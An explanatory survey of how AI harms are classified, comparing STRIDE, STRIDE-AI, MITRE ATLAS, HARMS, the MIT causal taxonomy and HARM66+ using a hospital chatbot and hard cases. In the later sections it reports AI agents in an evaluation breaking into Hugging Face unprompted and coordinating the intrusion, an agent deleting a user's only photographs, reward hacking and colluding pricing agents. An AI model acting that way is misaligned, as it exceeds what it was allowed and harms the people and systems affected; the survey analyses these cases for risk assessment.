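Suppose a hospital offers patients a chatbot that answers questions about symptoms and medicines. A patient signs in and types a question. The chatbot fetches the patient's record, writes an answer and saves an entry in a log. A minimal diagram has one interactor (the patient), one process (the chatbot), two data stores (the records and the log) and four data flows (the question, the answer, the fetched record and the log entry).

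The 27 checks consist of two for the patient, six for the chatbot, three for the records, four for the log and twelve for the data flows. The analyst would soon add more checks, because nobody in this diagram reads the log. The table compares the results with those from the six risk areas that Weidinger and colleagues set out for language models.

| Problem | STRIDE | Weidinger's six areas | Found by |
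|---|---|---|---|
| A stranger reads patients' records | Information disclosure | Information hazards | Both |
| Someone deletes an allergy from a record, so the chatbot recommends the wrong medicine | Tampering | Misinformation | Both, but STRIDE finds the cause and the harm list finds the effect |
| The log does not show who asked for which record | Repudiation | No matching area | STRIDE only |
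| The chatbot gives a wrong dose, and the patient trusts it | No matching threat | Misinformation; human-computer interaction | Harm list only |
| Patients who write in a less common language get worse answers | No matching threat | Discrimination, hate speech and exclusion | Harm list only |

The missing log entries are not on the harm list because nobody has been hurt yet. But if a patient takes the wrong dose, the hospital may need the log to find out what the chatbot told the patient and whether others received the same answer. An assessor who used only the harm list might not discover that entries are missing until after the first injury.

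The wrong dose doesn't fit STRIDE. Kohnfelder and Garg count data corruption from faulty code as tampering, even without an attacker. Here, though, the record is correct, the program is running as written, and the answer reaches the right patient unchanged, so all six properties hold. If "integrity" also meant that every answer had to be true, STRIDE would cover the wrong dose, but analysts would need medical knowledge to use it, because the diagram wouldn't help them tell whether a dose was right.

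The last row has the same problem. The chatbot is available to everyone who signs in, so an availability check would pass even if the chatbot's answers were much less reliable in one language. Both kinds of analysis find the leaked records, but the STRIDE analyst checks who can open the database, while someone using the harm list is more likely to ask what a leaked diagnosis could do to a patient's job or family.

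### Versions of STRIDE and attack catalogues for AI

Mauri and Damiani, in *STRIDE-AI*, a 2021 paper, keep the six threats but rewrite the properties for machine learning. Authenticity, for example, means that people can verify that a given output came from the model. Confidentiality means that using a model reveals nothing except its input and output. They define this part more exactly with a comparison. Take a model trained on a data set *f*, and a second model trained on the same data with one entry *e* replaced by a random entry *r*:

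f′ = f − {e} + {r}

The first model is confidential if someone observing it in use can learn no more about *e* than they could from observing the second. For the hospital, nobody could use the chatbot to find out what was in a particular patient's record, even if that record was in the training data.

STRIDE-AI also partly covers harms that involve no attacker. The analyst begins with the ways each type of data can fail, some of which are accidental. Raw data fails if it does not represent the population well enough, which could explain why the chatbot serves some patients badly. But the analyst must then link each failure to a violated security property. Mauri and Damiani define availability as producing "useful outputs, clearly distinguishable from random noise". A confident wrong dose is easy to distinguish from noise, so whether it counts as a failure depends on how strictly the analyst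 reads "useful". A team using the method can find the unrepresentative data without having to ask which patients are worse off.

MITRE, an American non-profit research organisation, maintains a much larger catalogue of attacks on AI called *ATLAS* (2020), short for "Adversarial Threat Landscape for AI Systems". Version 2026.07 has 16 tactics, which are an attacker's aims at different stages, such as gaining access to a model or stealing data. Each tactic includes techniques, which are methods for achieving that aim. MITRE labels techniques by maturity, using terms such as "feasible", "demonstrated" and "realized". Like Weidinger's label for anticipated risks, these labels let a catalogue include attacks before anyone has carried them out.

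ATLAS is growing quickly. *MITRE ATLAS Grows through Collaboration with CTID and Industry* (Cunningham and Dotter, 2026) reports that a project with 16 companies helped to develop more than 45 new techniques and sub-techniques and over 20 new case studies. MITRE has also moved to monthly releases. The additions should make ATLAS a better guide to attacks, including those on AI agents that act with little supervision. They do not help with mistakes the chatbot makes when no one is attacking it, because each of the 16 tactics is described as something an adversary does, in a description that begins "The adversary is".

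Even a large catalogue can be incomplete within security. Anthropic examined 832 accounts that it had banned for malicious cyber activity between March 2025 and March 2026, and mapped their owners' actions onto ATT&CK, MITRE's longer-established database of attacks on computer systems in general. IT-Online's *What Anthropic learned mapping a year’s worth of AI-enabled cyberthreats* (2026) reports Anthropic's conclusion that ATT&CK does not fully capture what makes attackers with AI dangerous. The number of techniques attackers used was a poor guide to their skill, since the least skilled used about 16 on average and the most skilled about 20. The stage of an attack at which they used AI was often a better guide. Anthropic included only accounts with enough detail to study, so the 832 may not represent all those it banned.

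### A threat model for abuse between people

People can use technology to harm others deliberately without breaking into it. An abusive partner, for example, may own the household's devices, know the passwords and use every feature as the manufacturer intended. *Threat Me Right* (Turk, Talas and Hutchings, 2025) proposes a threat model for such cases called HARMS, which stands for harassment, access and infiltration, restrictions, manipulation and tampering, and surveillance. Turk and colleagues point out that STRIDE covered only two of the five kinds of threat identified in an earlier study of technology in domestic abuse. The threats it missed include harmful messages and gaslighting (making people doubt their own memory).

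Three researchers analyzed a smart speaker with both HARMS and STRIDE. With HARMS, they found that an abuser could have hurtful messages read aloud, set alarms for the middle of the night, or register another adult as a child to limit what that person can do. With STRIDE, they found technical attacks such as disconnecting the mute button so that the microphone keeps listening. With both, they found that an abuser could change the owner's calendar and reminders. Because the same people did both analyses on a single device, the comparison illustrates how the models differ but doesn't measure how much other analysts would find with each.

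Turk and colleagues also compare the two models' categories. Harassment has no equivalent in STRIDE, and they list repudiation as having no equivalent in HARMS. However, HARMS partly covers repudiation, because their description of manipulation includes actions that nobody can trace to the abuser. Categories within HARMS also overlap. *Human HARMS*, a shorter account of the model by Turk, Talas and Hutchings, gives the example of publishing someone's private information online, which can involve both surveillance and harassment. They recommend using several threat models together.

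Their comparison also includes LINDDUN, a threat model for privacy. Non-repudiation is a property to protect in STRIDE but a threat in LINDDUN, because people sometimes have good reason to want no proof of what they did. HARMS includes a similar concern, since an abuser can use a device's history to monitor someone. The hospital's log helps to explain a wrong dose, but a controlling partner who shares the patient's login might use it to see every question the patient has asked.

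HARMS shifts the focus from the system to the people around it, which is a large part of what a harm taxonomy does. But it is still a threat model because it is used to look for malicious users, so it would have no category for a wrong dose or for poorer service in some languages.

### Whether one process can cover safety and security

In *Toward Comprehensive Risk Assessments and Assurance of AI-Based Systems*, a paper for the security company Trail of Bits, Khlaaf (2023) argues that security methods are the wrong starting point for studying the harms AI causes. Safety work aims to stop a system from harming its surroundings, while security work aims to protect the system from its surroundings, often from an attacker. On this view, adding threats to STRIDE would not fix the problem, because threat modelling starts by treating the system as the thing to protect.

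Khlaaf similarly objects that scoring methods borrowed from security, such as DREAD, are subjective. An analyst using DREAD scores each threat on damage, reproducibility, exploitability, affected users and discoverability. Shostack also complained that DREAD adds these scores without defining their scales. The method is particularly unsuited to the chatbot that gives a wrong dose, because exploitability has no clear meaning when nobody is exploiting anything.

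Khlaaf criticizes attempts to list every possible harm because they do not show how the harms apply to a particular system, how likely they are or how to find them. Khlaaf recommends assessing each intended use separately, using safety engineering methods such as hazard analysis. For the hospital, that would mean describing who uses the chatbot, for what purpose and under what conditions before deciding what might go wrong.

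Khlaaf still wants to keep threat modelling. An attacker may manipulate a model into causing harm, and privacy matters to both security and safety. Since a threat can count as a type of hazard, a threat model can form part of a wider safety assessment.

Microsoft, where STRIDE began, combines the two the other way round. Its *Proactively identifying, assessing, and addressing risk in AI systems* keeps threat modelling as the overall process but adds users' safety and their trust in the system's outputs to the assets it protects, alongside sensitive data. It recommends that teams consider people who rely on incorrect answers, overestimate what a system can do or use it for something its designers never intended. It also covers the reinforcement of bias and uneven performance across languages and cultures, which matter even if nobody intends harm. An analyst who followed this guidance would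 have good reason to look for both problems that STRIDE missed in the hospital's chatbot.

Microsoft's guidance also changes how teams set priorities. It advises them to give severe problems attention however rarely they occur, because a failure that happens once in a million interactions may happen thousands of times a day in a product used worldwide. A hospital chatbot with only 2,000 interactions a day would produce such a failure about once every 500 days, but the hospital would still be unwise to ignore it if it could kill someone.

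One process can include both kinds of analysis, and Khlaaf and Microsoft disagree mainly about which should contain the other. Combining them makes completeness harder to show, because Microsoft describes over-reliance and the other accidental problems as common patterns and does not derive them from a fixed set of properties, as the STRIDE threats were. A team could still show that it had made all 27 STRIDE checks on the chatbot, but it would have no comparable way to show that it had considered every harm to patients.

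A combined process is probably still the better choice for the hospital, mainly because of conflicts like the one over the log. If the teams were separate, one might recommend keeping every question indefinitely and the other deleting it the same day, and they might not learn of each other's advice. The combined team would need clinicians and people who speak the patients' languages as well as security engineers. Hernan and colleagues recommended giving parts of a STRIDE analysis to specialists, although they had network engineers in mind.

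## How harms without an attacker are classified

STRIDE has no category for a hospital chatbot that gives a patient the wrong dose, but a broad harm taxonomy needs one. Taxonomies sort harms without an attacker by cause, by kind of failure, by the level at which the harm appears, or by the pathway that leads to it. These schemes classify the wrong dose in mostly similar ways, but they are less consistent when a system works much as its makers intended and people still get hurt. Harms from AI systems that seem to act with a purpose of their own are the hardest to classify.

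### Cause: entity, intent and timing

Besides its seven domains, the MIT AI Risk Repository has a Causal Taxonomy, which classifies each risk by who or what causes it, whether the outcome was expected, and when it arises. Of the 1,725 entries, 1,480 had enough detail for Slattery and colleagues to classify them this way.

| Factor | Option | Meaning | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Entity | Human | A human decision or action causes the risk | 38% |
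| | AI | An AI system's decision or action causes it | 42% |
| | Other | It arises from humans and AI interacting, or the source does not make the cause clear | 21% |
| Intent | Intentional | An expected outcome of pursuing a goal | 35% |
| | Unintentional | An unexpected outcome of pursuing a goal | 35% |
| | Other | The source does not make the intent clear | 30% |
| Timing | Pre-deployment | Before the system is in use | 13% |
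| | Post-deployment | After it is in use | 62% |
| | Other | Both, or the source does not say | 25% |

A wrong dose recommended by an AI system is classified as a risk caused by AI, unintentional and post-deployment. Fraud that uses AI to imitate someone's voice is classified as caused by humans, intentional and post-deployment. These were the two most common combinations in the 2025 version, with 15% and 18% of all risks respectively. These shares show how often each kind of risk appears in risk frameworks, which may be quite different from how often the harm occurs.

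Under the MIT definition, a harm can be intentional even when there is no attacker. A company that replaces its translators with a language model expects them to lose work, so the harm is intentional, although nobody has attacked anyone or misused the model. Among the repository's entries on inequality and worse jobs, 35% are labeled intentional and 22% unintentional. The intentional share of all entries is also 35%, and it therefore includes some harms without an attacker.

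The "other" option for intent also combines risks that could arise either deliberately or by accident, such as some privacy risks, with risks whose source never mentions intent. The team started from Yampolskiy's 2016 taxonomy, which combined two times with four causes (on purpose, by mistake, the environment, and the AI system independently) to give eight pathways to dangerous AI. The team's first version for coding had five options for intent: intentional, unintentional, both, environmental and unclear. Coders found that they used "environmental" only when there was no actor, so the team moved it to another factor. The team later cut every factor to three options for simplicity, which is how "other" came to cover both kinds of risk. Readers can't tell how much of the 30% reflects real ambiguity and how much reflects incomplete description.

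*Astra* (2026), a framework for assessing AI risk, uses much the same three factors but divides timing into development, deployment and usage. It places both over-reliance and the malicious production of disinformation under usage, so the intent factor has to separate them. Its rule for the responsible entity assigns failures intrinsic to the design to the AI system and harm from intentional human action to the end user, but neither description fits well when a user believes a wrong answer in good faith.

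### Kind of failure and level of harm

In 2019, Microsoft published a list of the ways machine learning fails, divided mainly by intent. It classed a failure as intentional if an adversary subverted the system, for example by corrupting its training data, and as unintentional if the system produced a formally correct but unsafe result. Unintentional failures included reward hacking, in which a system scores well without doing what its designers wanted, and side effects, in which it damages something while pursuing its goal.

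This gave engineers a reason to look for harms without an attacker. But both halves of the list concern systems that fail, so they leave out harms from working models, such as when a scammer uses one to write convincing emails or a doctor trusts one too much.

Weidinger and colleagues, whose six areas of risk became the basis of the MIT domains, proposed a different division in 2023 for evaluating generative AI. It has three levels: capability (what a model produces), human interaction (what happens when people use it), and systemic impact (its effects on institutions, the economy and the environment once many people have it). For false information, evaluators might measure how often the model makes false statements, how often users believe them, and whether public trust in news declines.

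The three levels show where to look for evidence of a harm, regardless of intent. For example, a deliberate lie and an honest mistake may need the same study of what readers believe. The same harm can also need evidence from all three levels, so the levels work poorly as categories for counting incidents.

### Pathway: accident, misuse and structure

Zwetsloot and Dafoe (2019) argued in *Thinking About Risks From AI* that the usual division of AI risks into misuse and accidents leaves out a third category, structural risk. Misuse means that somebody uses AI unethically, most clearly out of malice, and an accident means that a system behaves in a way nobody intended. A structural risk arises when a technology changes the situation in which people make decisions. Suppose AI helps one country track another's hidden nuclear missiles. The second country may escalate first in a crisis because it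 fears losing its ability to retaliate. War could follow even though every system worked as intended, nobody misused one and no AI took part in the fighting.

"Thinking About Risks From AI: Accidents, Misuse and Structure" roughly distinguishes the pathways by imagining one person behaving differently. If a less malicious user or a more careful engineer would make the harm much less likely, it is misuse or an accident. If the risk would stay about the same, the cause is structural. The article compares this to an avalanche, where it may be more useful to know why the slope became so steep than what set off the slide.

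The fatal Uber crash of 2018 is harder to classify. Commentators first blamed the car's vision system, which would make the crash an accident. Later investigations showed that the car had detected the pedestrian early enough to brake, but engineers had turned off the emergency braking. They feared that an oversensitive system would make the car look worse than its competitors, and they felt pressure to impress a new chief executive who was reportedly considering cutting the self-driving unit. A more careful engineer might have prevented the crash, but other engineers in the same position would still have faced that pressure.

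Zwetsloot and Dafoe present structure as an additional way of looking at a risk, which can apply to accidents and misuse too. *Clarifications about structural risk from AI* states this overlap explicitly. It adds that people could reserve the term "structural risk" for risks in which structural causes are especially important, but the category would then have vague boundaries.

The word "accident" is also contentious. Krueger (2023), in *Why I hate the "accident vs. misuse" AI x-risk dichotomy*, objects that the word makes a harm sound unpredictable and so excuses developers who ignored an obvious danger. Some commenters disagreed. Rohin Shah pointed out that people call the Boeing 737 Max crashes accidents and still blame Boeing. Seb Farquhar took Krueger to be describing negligence, which sits between accident and misuse because nobody wants the harm but somebody should have prevented it.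 The disagreement is partly about wording, but a classification with only accidents and misuse does not distinguish an engineer who could not have known about a danger from one who did not check for it.

The *International AI Safety Report 2026*, which summarises scientific evidence for policymakers, similarly divides risks into malicious use, malfunctions and systemic risks. Inside Privacy's *International AI Safety Report 2026 Examines AI Capabilities, Risks, and Safeguards* describes malfunctions as cases where systems fail or operate outside their intended parameters, and systemic risks as broader harms to society. IISD's *Expert Report Identifies AI Risks, Recommends Solutions* lists unreliability and loss of control under malfunctions, and effects on the labour market and human autonomy under systemic risks.

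Here, a "systemic" risk has effects that spread across society, while a "structural" risk comes from incentives and circumstances. The Uber crash had structural causes, but it killed one person and was not a systemic harm.

### Five hard cases

The table applies the schemes' definitions to five cases. The ambulance example comes from research on driving models, and the other four are invented.

| Case | MIT Causal Taxonomy | Microsoft, 2019 | Weidinger's levels | Zwetsloot and Dafoe | International report |
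|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Doctors stop checking a tool that is nearly always right | Human or other; unintentional | Unintentional, if it is a failure at all | Human interaction | Accident, with structural causes if doctors are short of time | Malfunction or systemic |
| Users grieve when a company withdraws a companion chatbot | Human; intent disputed | No failure | Human interaction | No clear place | Systemic, loosely |
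| An agent told to free up disk space deletes the only copies of a user's photographs | AI; unintentional | Unintentional | Capability and human interaction | Accident | Malfunction |
| Publishers replace illustrators with generated book covers, one cover at a time | Human; intentional | No failure | Systemic impact | Structural | Systemic |
| Two self-driving systems block an ambulance | AI; unintentional | Unintentional | No clear level | Accident or structural | Malfunction or systemic |

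Different labels in the same row do not necessarily conflict. "Human interaction" and "accident", for example, can both be true of the same injury. Sidhu and colleagues argue that several taxonomies can coexist when they answer different questions, but that conflicting definitions of an incident cause trouble because legal duties depend on them. A conflict matters only when an assessor has to choose one label and the choice changes who should act.

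Over-reliance produces such a conflict. Suppose a diagnostic tool is wrong in 5% of cases, and doctors check every answer and catch 90% of the errors. Errors then reach patients in 0.5% of cases. A better version is wrong in only 1% of cases, but doctors have come to trust it and check only one answer in ten, catching 90% of the errors in the answers they check. Errors now reach patients in 0.91% of cases. An assessor who looks only for system failures would record an improvement even though more patients were getting wrong diagnoses.

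The categories in the Australian Department of Industry, Science and Resources' *International AI safety report 2026* divide this harm in two. The report gives misleading information as an example of a malfunction, which would cover the tool's errors, but the doctors' lost habit of checking fits more naturally under risks to human autonomy. The MIT coders also found no single cause for over-reliance and unsafe use, attributing 45% of these entries to humans, 23% to AI and 32% to "other". Their published definition of "other" explicitly includes risks that arise from people and AI interacting, which seems to describe the doctors best. But the shorter wording on the website, MIT AI Risk Initiative's *What are the risks of Artificial Intelligence?*, mentions only "some other reason or ambiguous", so someone using it might reasonably attribute the harm to the doctors.

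The companion chatbot case is hard to classify because "intent" is ambiguous. The company closes the service to save money and knows that some users will be distressed. That harm is intentional if intent covers any expected outcome, but not if the company must have wanted it. Krueger raised the same ambiguity in the comments, asking whether "intend" means seeking an outcome or merely being able to predict it. CSET's definition has a different problem. It requires a direct link between an AI system's behaviour and the harm, but here the system is no longer running. A taxonomy of harms works better here. The MIT subdomain for over-reliance includes emotional dependence, so an assessor who used it before launch would at least have a reason to plan for closing the service.

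The schemes agree most about the deleted photographs, but only if the coder records the outcome as the loss of the photographs, which is the harm, rather than the deletion of files. The agent expected to delete files, since that was its task, but did not expect to destroy something irreplaceable, so the loss is unintentional. If the coder recorded the deletion instead, the case would be intentional. The classification doesn't settle the remedy. Developers could train the agent to recognise valuable files, or they could make it ask the user before deleting anything.

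In the book cover example, suppose 1,000 small publishers each save a $500 fee. No publisher has acted unreasonably, but illustrators as a group have lost $500,000. This harm fits the structural, systemic and systemic-impact categories, but schemes built around failures can't record it because nothing failed. Sidhu and colleagues list counting the harm from one model when it is spread across many people as an open problem. An incident record also needs an event, and here there may be none that anyone would think to report.

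Environmental harm builds up in the same way, and its intent is also hard to classify. The MIT coders, who followed the wording of their sources, marked 67% of the entries on it as unintentional. Krueger objects that "a known side-effect is not an accident", and a company that runs a data centre knows that the centre will use electricity.

In the ambulance example, each system may be safe alone and work correctly by its own standards. Slattery and colleagues describe research in which driving models trained on American and Indian conventions for yielding to emergency vehicles blocked traffic in 77.5% of scenarios, although both aimed to clear the way. This harm is too local to count easily as systemic, and Weidinger's middle level covers people interacting with a system but not systems interacting with each other.

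The ambulance case is what the MIT team calls miscoordination. The team's subdomain for multi-agent risks also covers conflict, in which agents with different goals compete harmfully, and collusion, in which agents cooperate in ways people do not want. For instance, pricing systems might learn to keep prices high together because that earns the most. The high prices would then count as intentional harm, because they would be an expected outcome of pursuing a goal, and the subdomain would contain both intentional and unintentional harms. The coders marked 28% of the subdomain's entries as intentional and 43% as unintentional.

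### When an AI system seems to have intentions

The hardest cases to classify are those where any intent belongs to the AI system itself. In July 2026, OpenAI agents in a cybersecurity evaluation broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, without a human attacker directing them. The agents coordinated the attack over several days, according to METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026), an outside evaluator's report.

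The international report would probably classify such a case as a malfunction, because it puts loss of control in that category. But "malfunction" is an odd word for a deliberate intrusion, and the attacked company's security staff would want the case classified as an attack. The division into accident and misuse is also hard to apply, because no person misused the agents and their actions served a purpose. The MIT scheme can record the harm as caused by AI, intentional and pre-deployment, since the team takes deployment to mean use by end users. This describes the case more accurately but omits what the people running the evaluation intended.

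The MIT definition treats a harm as intentional if it was an expected outcome of pursuing a goal, whether or not the AI system has a mind. When the team first coded Yampolskiy's pathways, it classified an AI system that becomes dangerous independently as unintentional, which makes sense if intent means what people wanted. Coders later found the definitions of intent underspecified, and the team rewrote them. In the current version, coders attributed 51% of the entries on AI pursuing its own goals to intentional action by AI and 6% to unintentional action by AI.

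One expert reviewer also objected to calling the cause of a risk its "actor", because an AI tool might be no more an actor than a gun is. The team changed the word to "entity", which avoids the objection but doesn't settle when a tool becomes an agent.

An alternative is to classify by the developers' intentions alone. In the comments on Krueger's post, Rob Bensinger suggested that a would-be dictator who builds an AI system and loses control of it belongs under accidents, because the developer's aims no longer affect the result. This rule is easier to apply than one that requires judging the system's goals. But it puts an agent that breaks into another company's systems in the same category as one that misreads a file name, and the two need very different defences.

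Finding out what a system was pursuing takes an investigation. The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root cause investigations* reports that METR wants AI companies to log such incidents systematically and examine the most serious ones in depth. Investigators would look for the "motives" (METR's quotation marks) behind the behaviour and for how training and deployment conditions produced them. Someone has to classify an incident before its investigation is finished, and some incidents will never be investigated.

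### Intent as a separate attribute

A taxonomy that first divides harms into intentional and unintentional makes coders judge intent when they often know least about the case. If the judgment turns out to be wrong, the case moves to a different branch and the counts in both change. The division also separates people who suffered the same harm. The MIT Domain Taxonomy has this problem in part, because its misinformation domain covers falsehoods that AI produces inadvertently, while deliberate disinformation goes under malicious actors. If two people poison themselves after reading the same false remedy, their cases could go in different domains depending on why somebody generated the text, which the coder has to guess if nobody knows who generated it.

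The same taxonomy handles privacy better. One subdomain covers sensitive information that AI systems leak or infer, whatever the motive. It includes the accidental disclosure of confidential material by Samsung employees who used ChatGPT for coding, and the use of crafted prompts to extract private data. An assessor who reaches this category has reason to consider both mistakes and attacks, and can filter by intent in the Causal Taxonomy to see only the attacks.

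The AI Incident Database's *List of taxonomies* shows separate fields for risk domain, entity, timing and intent under the MIT taxonomies. If investigators later discover that an apparent mistake was sabotage, an editor can change the intent field without reclassifying the harm.

Putting intent at the top of a taxonomy helps because its categories often match the teams that will respond. A company responds to an attacker by closing accounts or calling the police, and to an honest error by fixing the system or warning its users. A prominent heading for harms without an attacker may also remind security staff to consider them. Recording intent in a separate field can direct cases to teams just as well, but it is a weaker reminder. Assessors can compensate by considering at least one deliberate and one accidental way each harm could happen.

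Checking every combination of the three MIT factors and the 24 subdomains would be impractical. The factors combine in 27 ways, which gives 648 combinations across the subdomains, and many of those would make little sense, such as an accidental scam.

A single intent field also records too little about cases involving AI agents. In the case of the deleted photographs, the user wanted more disk space, the developer wanted a useful product, and the agent was carrying out its assigned task. None of them intended the loss. In a case of fraud, the user wants the harm and the developer does not, while the system may only be following instructions. Separate fields for the user, the developer and the system would record these differences, as long as "unknown" and "mixed" were separate answers. The fields would take longer to fill in, and coders would often have to enter "unknown" for the system's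 goal. The answers would still be more informative than the present "other", because they would show which cases need investigating.

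## Formal criteria and comparisons between taxonomies

A separate field for intent is what taxonomy designers call a dimension, and they have written rules for how dimensions and categories should fit together. An assessor can check a harm taxonomy against these rules, or compare it with other lists, without collecting new data about AI systems. The rules help the assessor find overlapping or duplicate categories, while comparison is better for finding missing ones, as long as another list includes them.

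### Conditions for ending taxonomy development

Nickerson, Varshney and Muntermann (2013), in *A method for taxonomy development and its application in information systems*, surveyed 73 papers that proposed new taxonomies and found that 30 did not identify their method. They proposed a method of their own, in which the builder examines cases, revises the taxonomy and repeats the process until it meets a list of conditions. They define a taxonomy as a set of *n* dimensions, each with at least two characteristics:

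T = {Dᵢ, i = 1, …, n | Dᵢ = {Cᵢⱼ, j = 1, …, kᵢ; kᵢ ≥ 2}}

A dimension works like a question about each case, and its characteristics are the possible answers. In the MIT Causal Taxonomy, for example, intent is a dimension with the characteristics "intentional", "unintentional" and "other". A dimension's characteristics must be mutually exclusive, so that no case has more than one, and collectively exhaustive, so that every case has at least one.

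Besides this basic definition, Nickerson and colleagues list eight objective conditions for stopping. The table gives an invented example of how a harm taxonomy might fail each one.

| Objective condition | Example of a failure |
|---|---|
| The builder has examined every case or a representative sample | The sample contains only news reports in English |
| The last round did not merge or split any cases | The builder has just decided that one incident was really two |
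| Every characteristic has at least one case | No case falls under "harm to wildlife" |
| The last round added no dimensions or characteristics | The latest cases required a new category for grief |
| The last round did not merge or split any dimensions or characteristics | The builder has just divided privacy into leaks and surveillance |
| No dimension repeats another | "Intent" and "deliberateness" are separate fields |
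| No characteristic repeats another in its dimension | "Fraud" and "scams" are separate kinds of harm |
| No combination of characteristics repeats another | Two places in the grid both mean an accidental injury caused by AI |

A taxonomy meets the five subjective conditions if it is concise (it has few enough dimensions to be manageable, perhaps five to nine), robust (it has enough dimensions to tell cases apart), comprehensive (it can classify every case), extendible (it is easy to add to) and explanatory (it helps people understand the cases it sorts).

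Nickerson and colleagues' criterion "comprehensive" comes closest to completeness. They call a taxonomy comprehensive if it can classify all known objects in its field, or if it includes every dimension of interest. A harm taxonomy can meet the first standard and still miss a harm that nobody has recorded, because the standard covers only known objects.

The objective condition that every characteristic must have at least one case can even make a harm taxonomy less complete, because the builder must delete any characteristic for which they can't find a case. A builder who counted only past incidents as cases would have had to delete the anticipated risks in Weidinger's 2022 taxonomy. Builders can avoid this by accepting plausible scenarios as cases.

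The method is less strict about empty combinations of characteristics. Nickerson and colleagues tried it on mobile phone applications and suggested that an empty combination might point to an application that nobody had built yet. Assessors can look for harms in the same way. In the 2025 version of the MIT repository, for instance, coders marked none of the risks to the welfare of AI systems as intentional, so an assessor might ask whether somebody could deliberately mistreat a system that can suffer. This is probably the method's most useful feature for finding missing harms, although it only recombines dimensions that the builder has already chosen.

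Nickerson and colleagues describe the subjective conditions as necessary but not sufficient for a useful taxonomy. The only sufficient condition they offer is that other people use the taxonomy, which they admit is circular.

Slattery and colleagues, who built the MIT repository, judge that AI risk taxonomies generally fall short of these standards. They say the taxonomies lack mutual exclusivity, collective exhaustiveness or parsimony, are static or rest on arbitrary criteria, and tend to describe risks without explaining them. These criticisms closely follow a list of weaknesses that Nickerson and colleagues took from the sociologist Kenneth Bailey. Slattery's team criticised the taxonomies in general and did not publish a score for each framework.

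The team acknowledges that its own Domain Taxonomy fails one of the tests because its domains are not mutually exclusive. AI-generated disinformation, for example, could belong under misinformation or malicious actors. Coders put each risk in the single most relevant category, which prevents double counting but makes the totals depend on their choices. The team considered the taxonomy complete only "for the set of risks described" in its database. This claim is much narrower than completeness for all AI risks, and a builder can check it.

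### HARM66+ and its tests

*In Quest of an Extensible Multi-Level Harm Taxonomy for Adversarial AI* (Khan and Prithula, 2026) makes stronger claims for its taxonomy, HARM66+, which is designed to be mutually exclusive, complete and stable. It lists 66 or more types of harm in eleven categories. Five cover harm to the world around individuals: the environment, digital technology, physical infrastructure, the economy, and society and politics. The other six cover harm to people's bodies, minds, reputations, relationships, legal and political freedoms, and finances or work. Khan and Prithula expect additions mainly at the lowest level.

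The HARM66+ paper states that its taxonomy can classify all the harm in more than 1,500 incidents from the AIAAIC repository, as well as 13 risk categories from a review of 1,781 documents. But it does not say who classified the incidents, how many fell into each category or what counted as a fit. One of the taxonomy's types, "AI and Automation Harm", could cover almost any AI incident. Without a breakdown, readers cannot tell whether the incidents fitted specific categories or ended up in broad ones like this.

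Khan and Prithula also checked HARM66+ against future harms portrayed in 16 major works of science fiction. This is sensible because fiction includes harms that no incident database can contain. But they do not name the works or report the results, so readers cannot repeat the check or learn which harms were hardest to place.

They give much more detail about a comparison with eleven ethical theories, including utilitarianism, deontology, the ethics of care and environmental ethics. For each category, they record whether each theory treats the harm as a direct, indirect or conditional concern, or is neutral. Their averages imply that these answers score 3, 2, 1 and 0 respectively. Physical or medical harm has the highest average, 2.91, and digital and technological harm the lowest, 1.64. They report a strong consensus for nine categories and a moderate one for the other two, all statistically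 significant.

The statistical significance means little. The published figures match a test of whether the average score differs from zero. No theory was neutral about any category, and any eleven scores between 1 and 3 would pass that test. The agreement between theories is more interesting because it suggests that people with different moral views would accept each category as a real harm, but it doesn't show whether the theories recognise harms missing from the list.

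HARM66+ may be missing one harm. Elsewhere in the same paper, Khan and Prithula list artificial lifeforms among the entities that can suffer harm. HARM66+ has types for harm to animals and plants, but none that clearly covers harm to an artificial being.

### Why removing categories cannot reveal a missing one

Khan and Prithula's most distinctive test was to remove one category at a time and ask whether some ethically important harms could no longer be expressed without losing moral meaning. If so, the category was needed. They report that every category was needed.

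The test can reveal a redundant category. For example, a taxonomy might have one category for financial loss and another for pensioners' financial loss. If the second were removed, its cases would all still fit in the first, so the second category fails the test unless the victim's age matters morally.

It cannot reveal a missing category, because it considers only harms that the taxonomy already covers. Let C₁ to Cₙ be the sets of harms that the categories cover, and H the set of all harms within the taxonomy's scope. Category *k* passes if it contains at least one harm that no other category contains:

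Cₖ ⊄ C₁ ∪ … ∪ Cₖ₋₁ ∪ Cₖ₊₁ ∪ … ∪ Cₙ

Completeness requires something different, that every harm in H belongs to at least one category:

H ⊆ C₁ ∪ … ∪ Cₙ

The set H does not appear in the first condition, so a taxonomy can pass the test however many harms it omits. A list with only physical injury, financial loss and discrimination would pass, because removing any of the three would leave some harms without a category. But the list would still have no category for a privacy violation that causes none of those three harms.

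A list that passes will still pass after a category is deleted, because each remaining category still contains a harm that the others do not. If all eleven categories of HARM66+ pass, so would the ten left after deleting environmental harm, and so would any of the 2,046 shorter lists made from them. The test therefore can't measure completeness, because it gives the same result for the full taxonomy and for a single category taken from it.

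Passing doesn't establish mutual exclusivity either, since two categories can overlap heavily as long as each has something of its own. HARM66+ lists both fraud and harm to employment under economic harm and again under personal financial harm. In an example of the taxonomy's use, Khan and Prithula link a student's loss of control to automated decisions with three types of harm. Recording several types is reasonable when the purpose is to find everything that could go wrong, but it doesn't meet the requirement that each case fit exactly one category.

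### How much each framework covers

Khan and Prithula also suggest using HARM66+ to check lists of harms drawn up for particular settings. In one example, a university using AI to grade essays has considered bias, data quality and security. Going through HARM66+, its staff would also find loss of agency, stress from unexplained judgements and declining trust in the university's qualifications. Unlike removing categories, this comparison can find gaps, because the larger list contains specific items that the smaller one lacks.

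The MIT team made the same kind of comparison on a much larger scale, recording which subdomains of their taxonomy each existing framework mentioned. In the first review, in 2024, the average framework mentioned 34% of the 23 subdomains. The most comprehensive, a paper on advanced AI assistants by Gabriel and colleagues, mentioned 16, or 70%. Slattery told MIT's Initiative on the Digital Economy that the key finding was "significant gaps in existing risk frameworks".

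In the 2025 version, which had 24 subdomains, the median framework mentioned eight. The most complete was a 2024 paper by Gipiškis and colleagues on risk sources in general-purpose AI, with a published total of 19 (79%). The published totals appear to leave out the new subdomain for multi-agent risks, because Hammond's paper, which covers only that subdomain, has a total of zero. The real figure for the Gipiškis paper is therefore probably 20 (83%).

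The share of frameworks that mention each subdomain varies enormously:

| Subdomain | 2024 version | 2025 version |
|---|---|---|
| Unfair discrimination and misrepresentation | 63% | 63% |
| Cyberattacks, weapons and mass harm | 54% | 57% |
| Lack of capability or robustness | 59% | 56% |
| Overreliance and unsafe use | 24% | 32% |
| Competitive dynamics | 12% | 21% |
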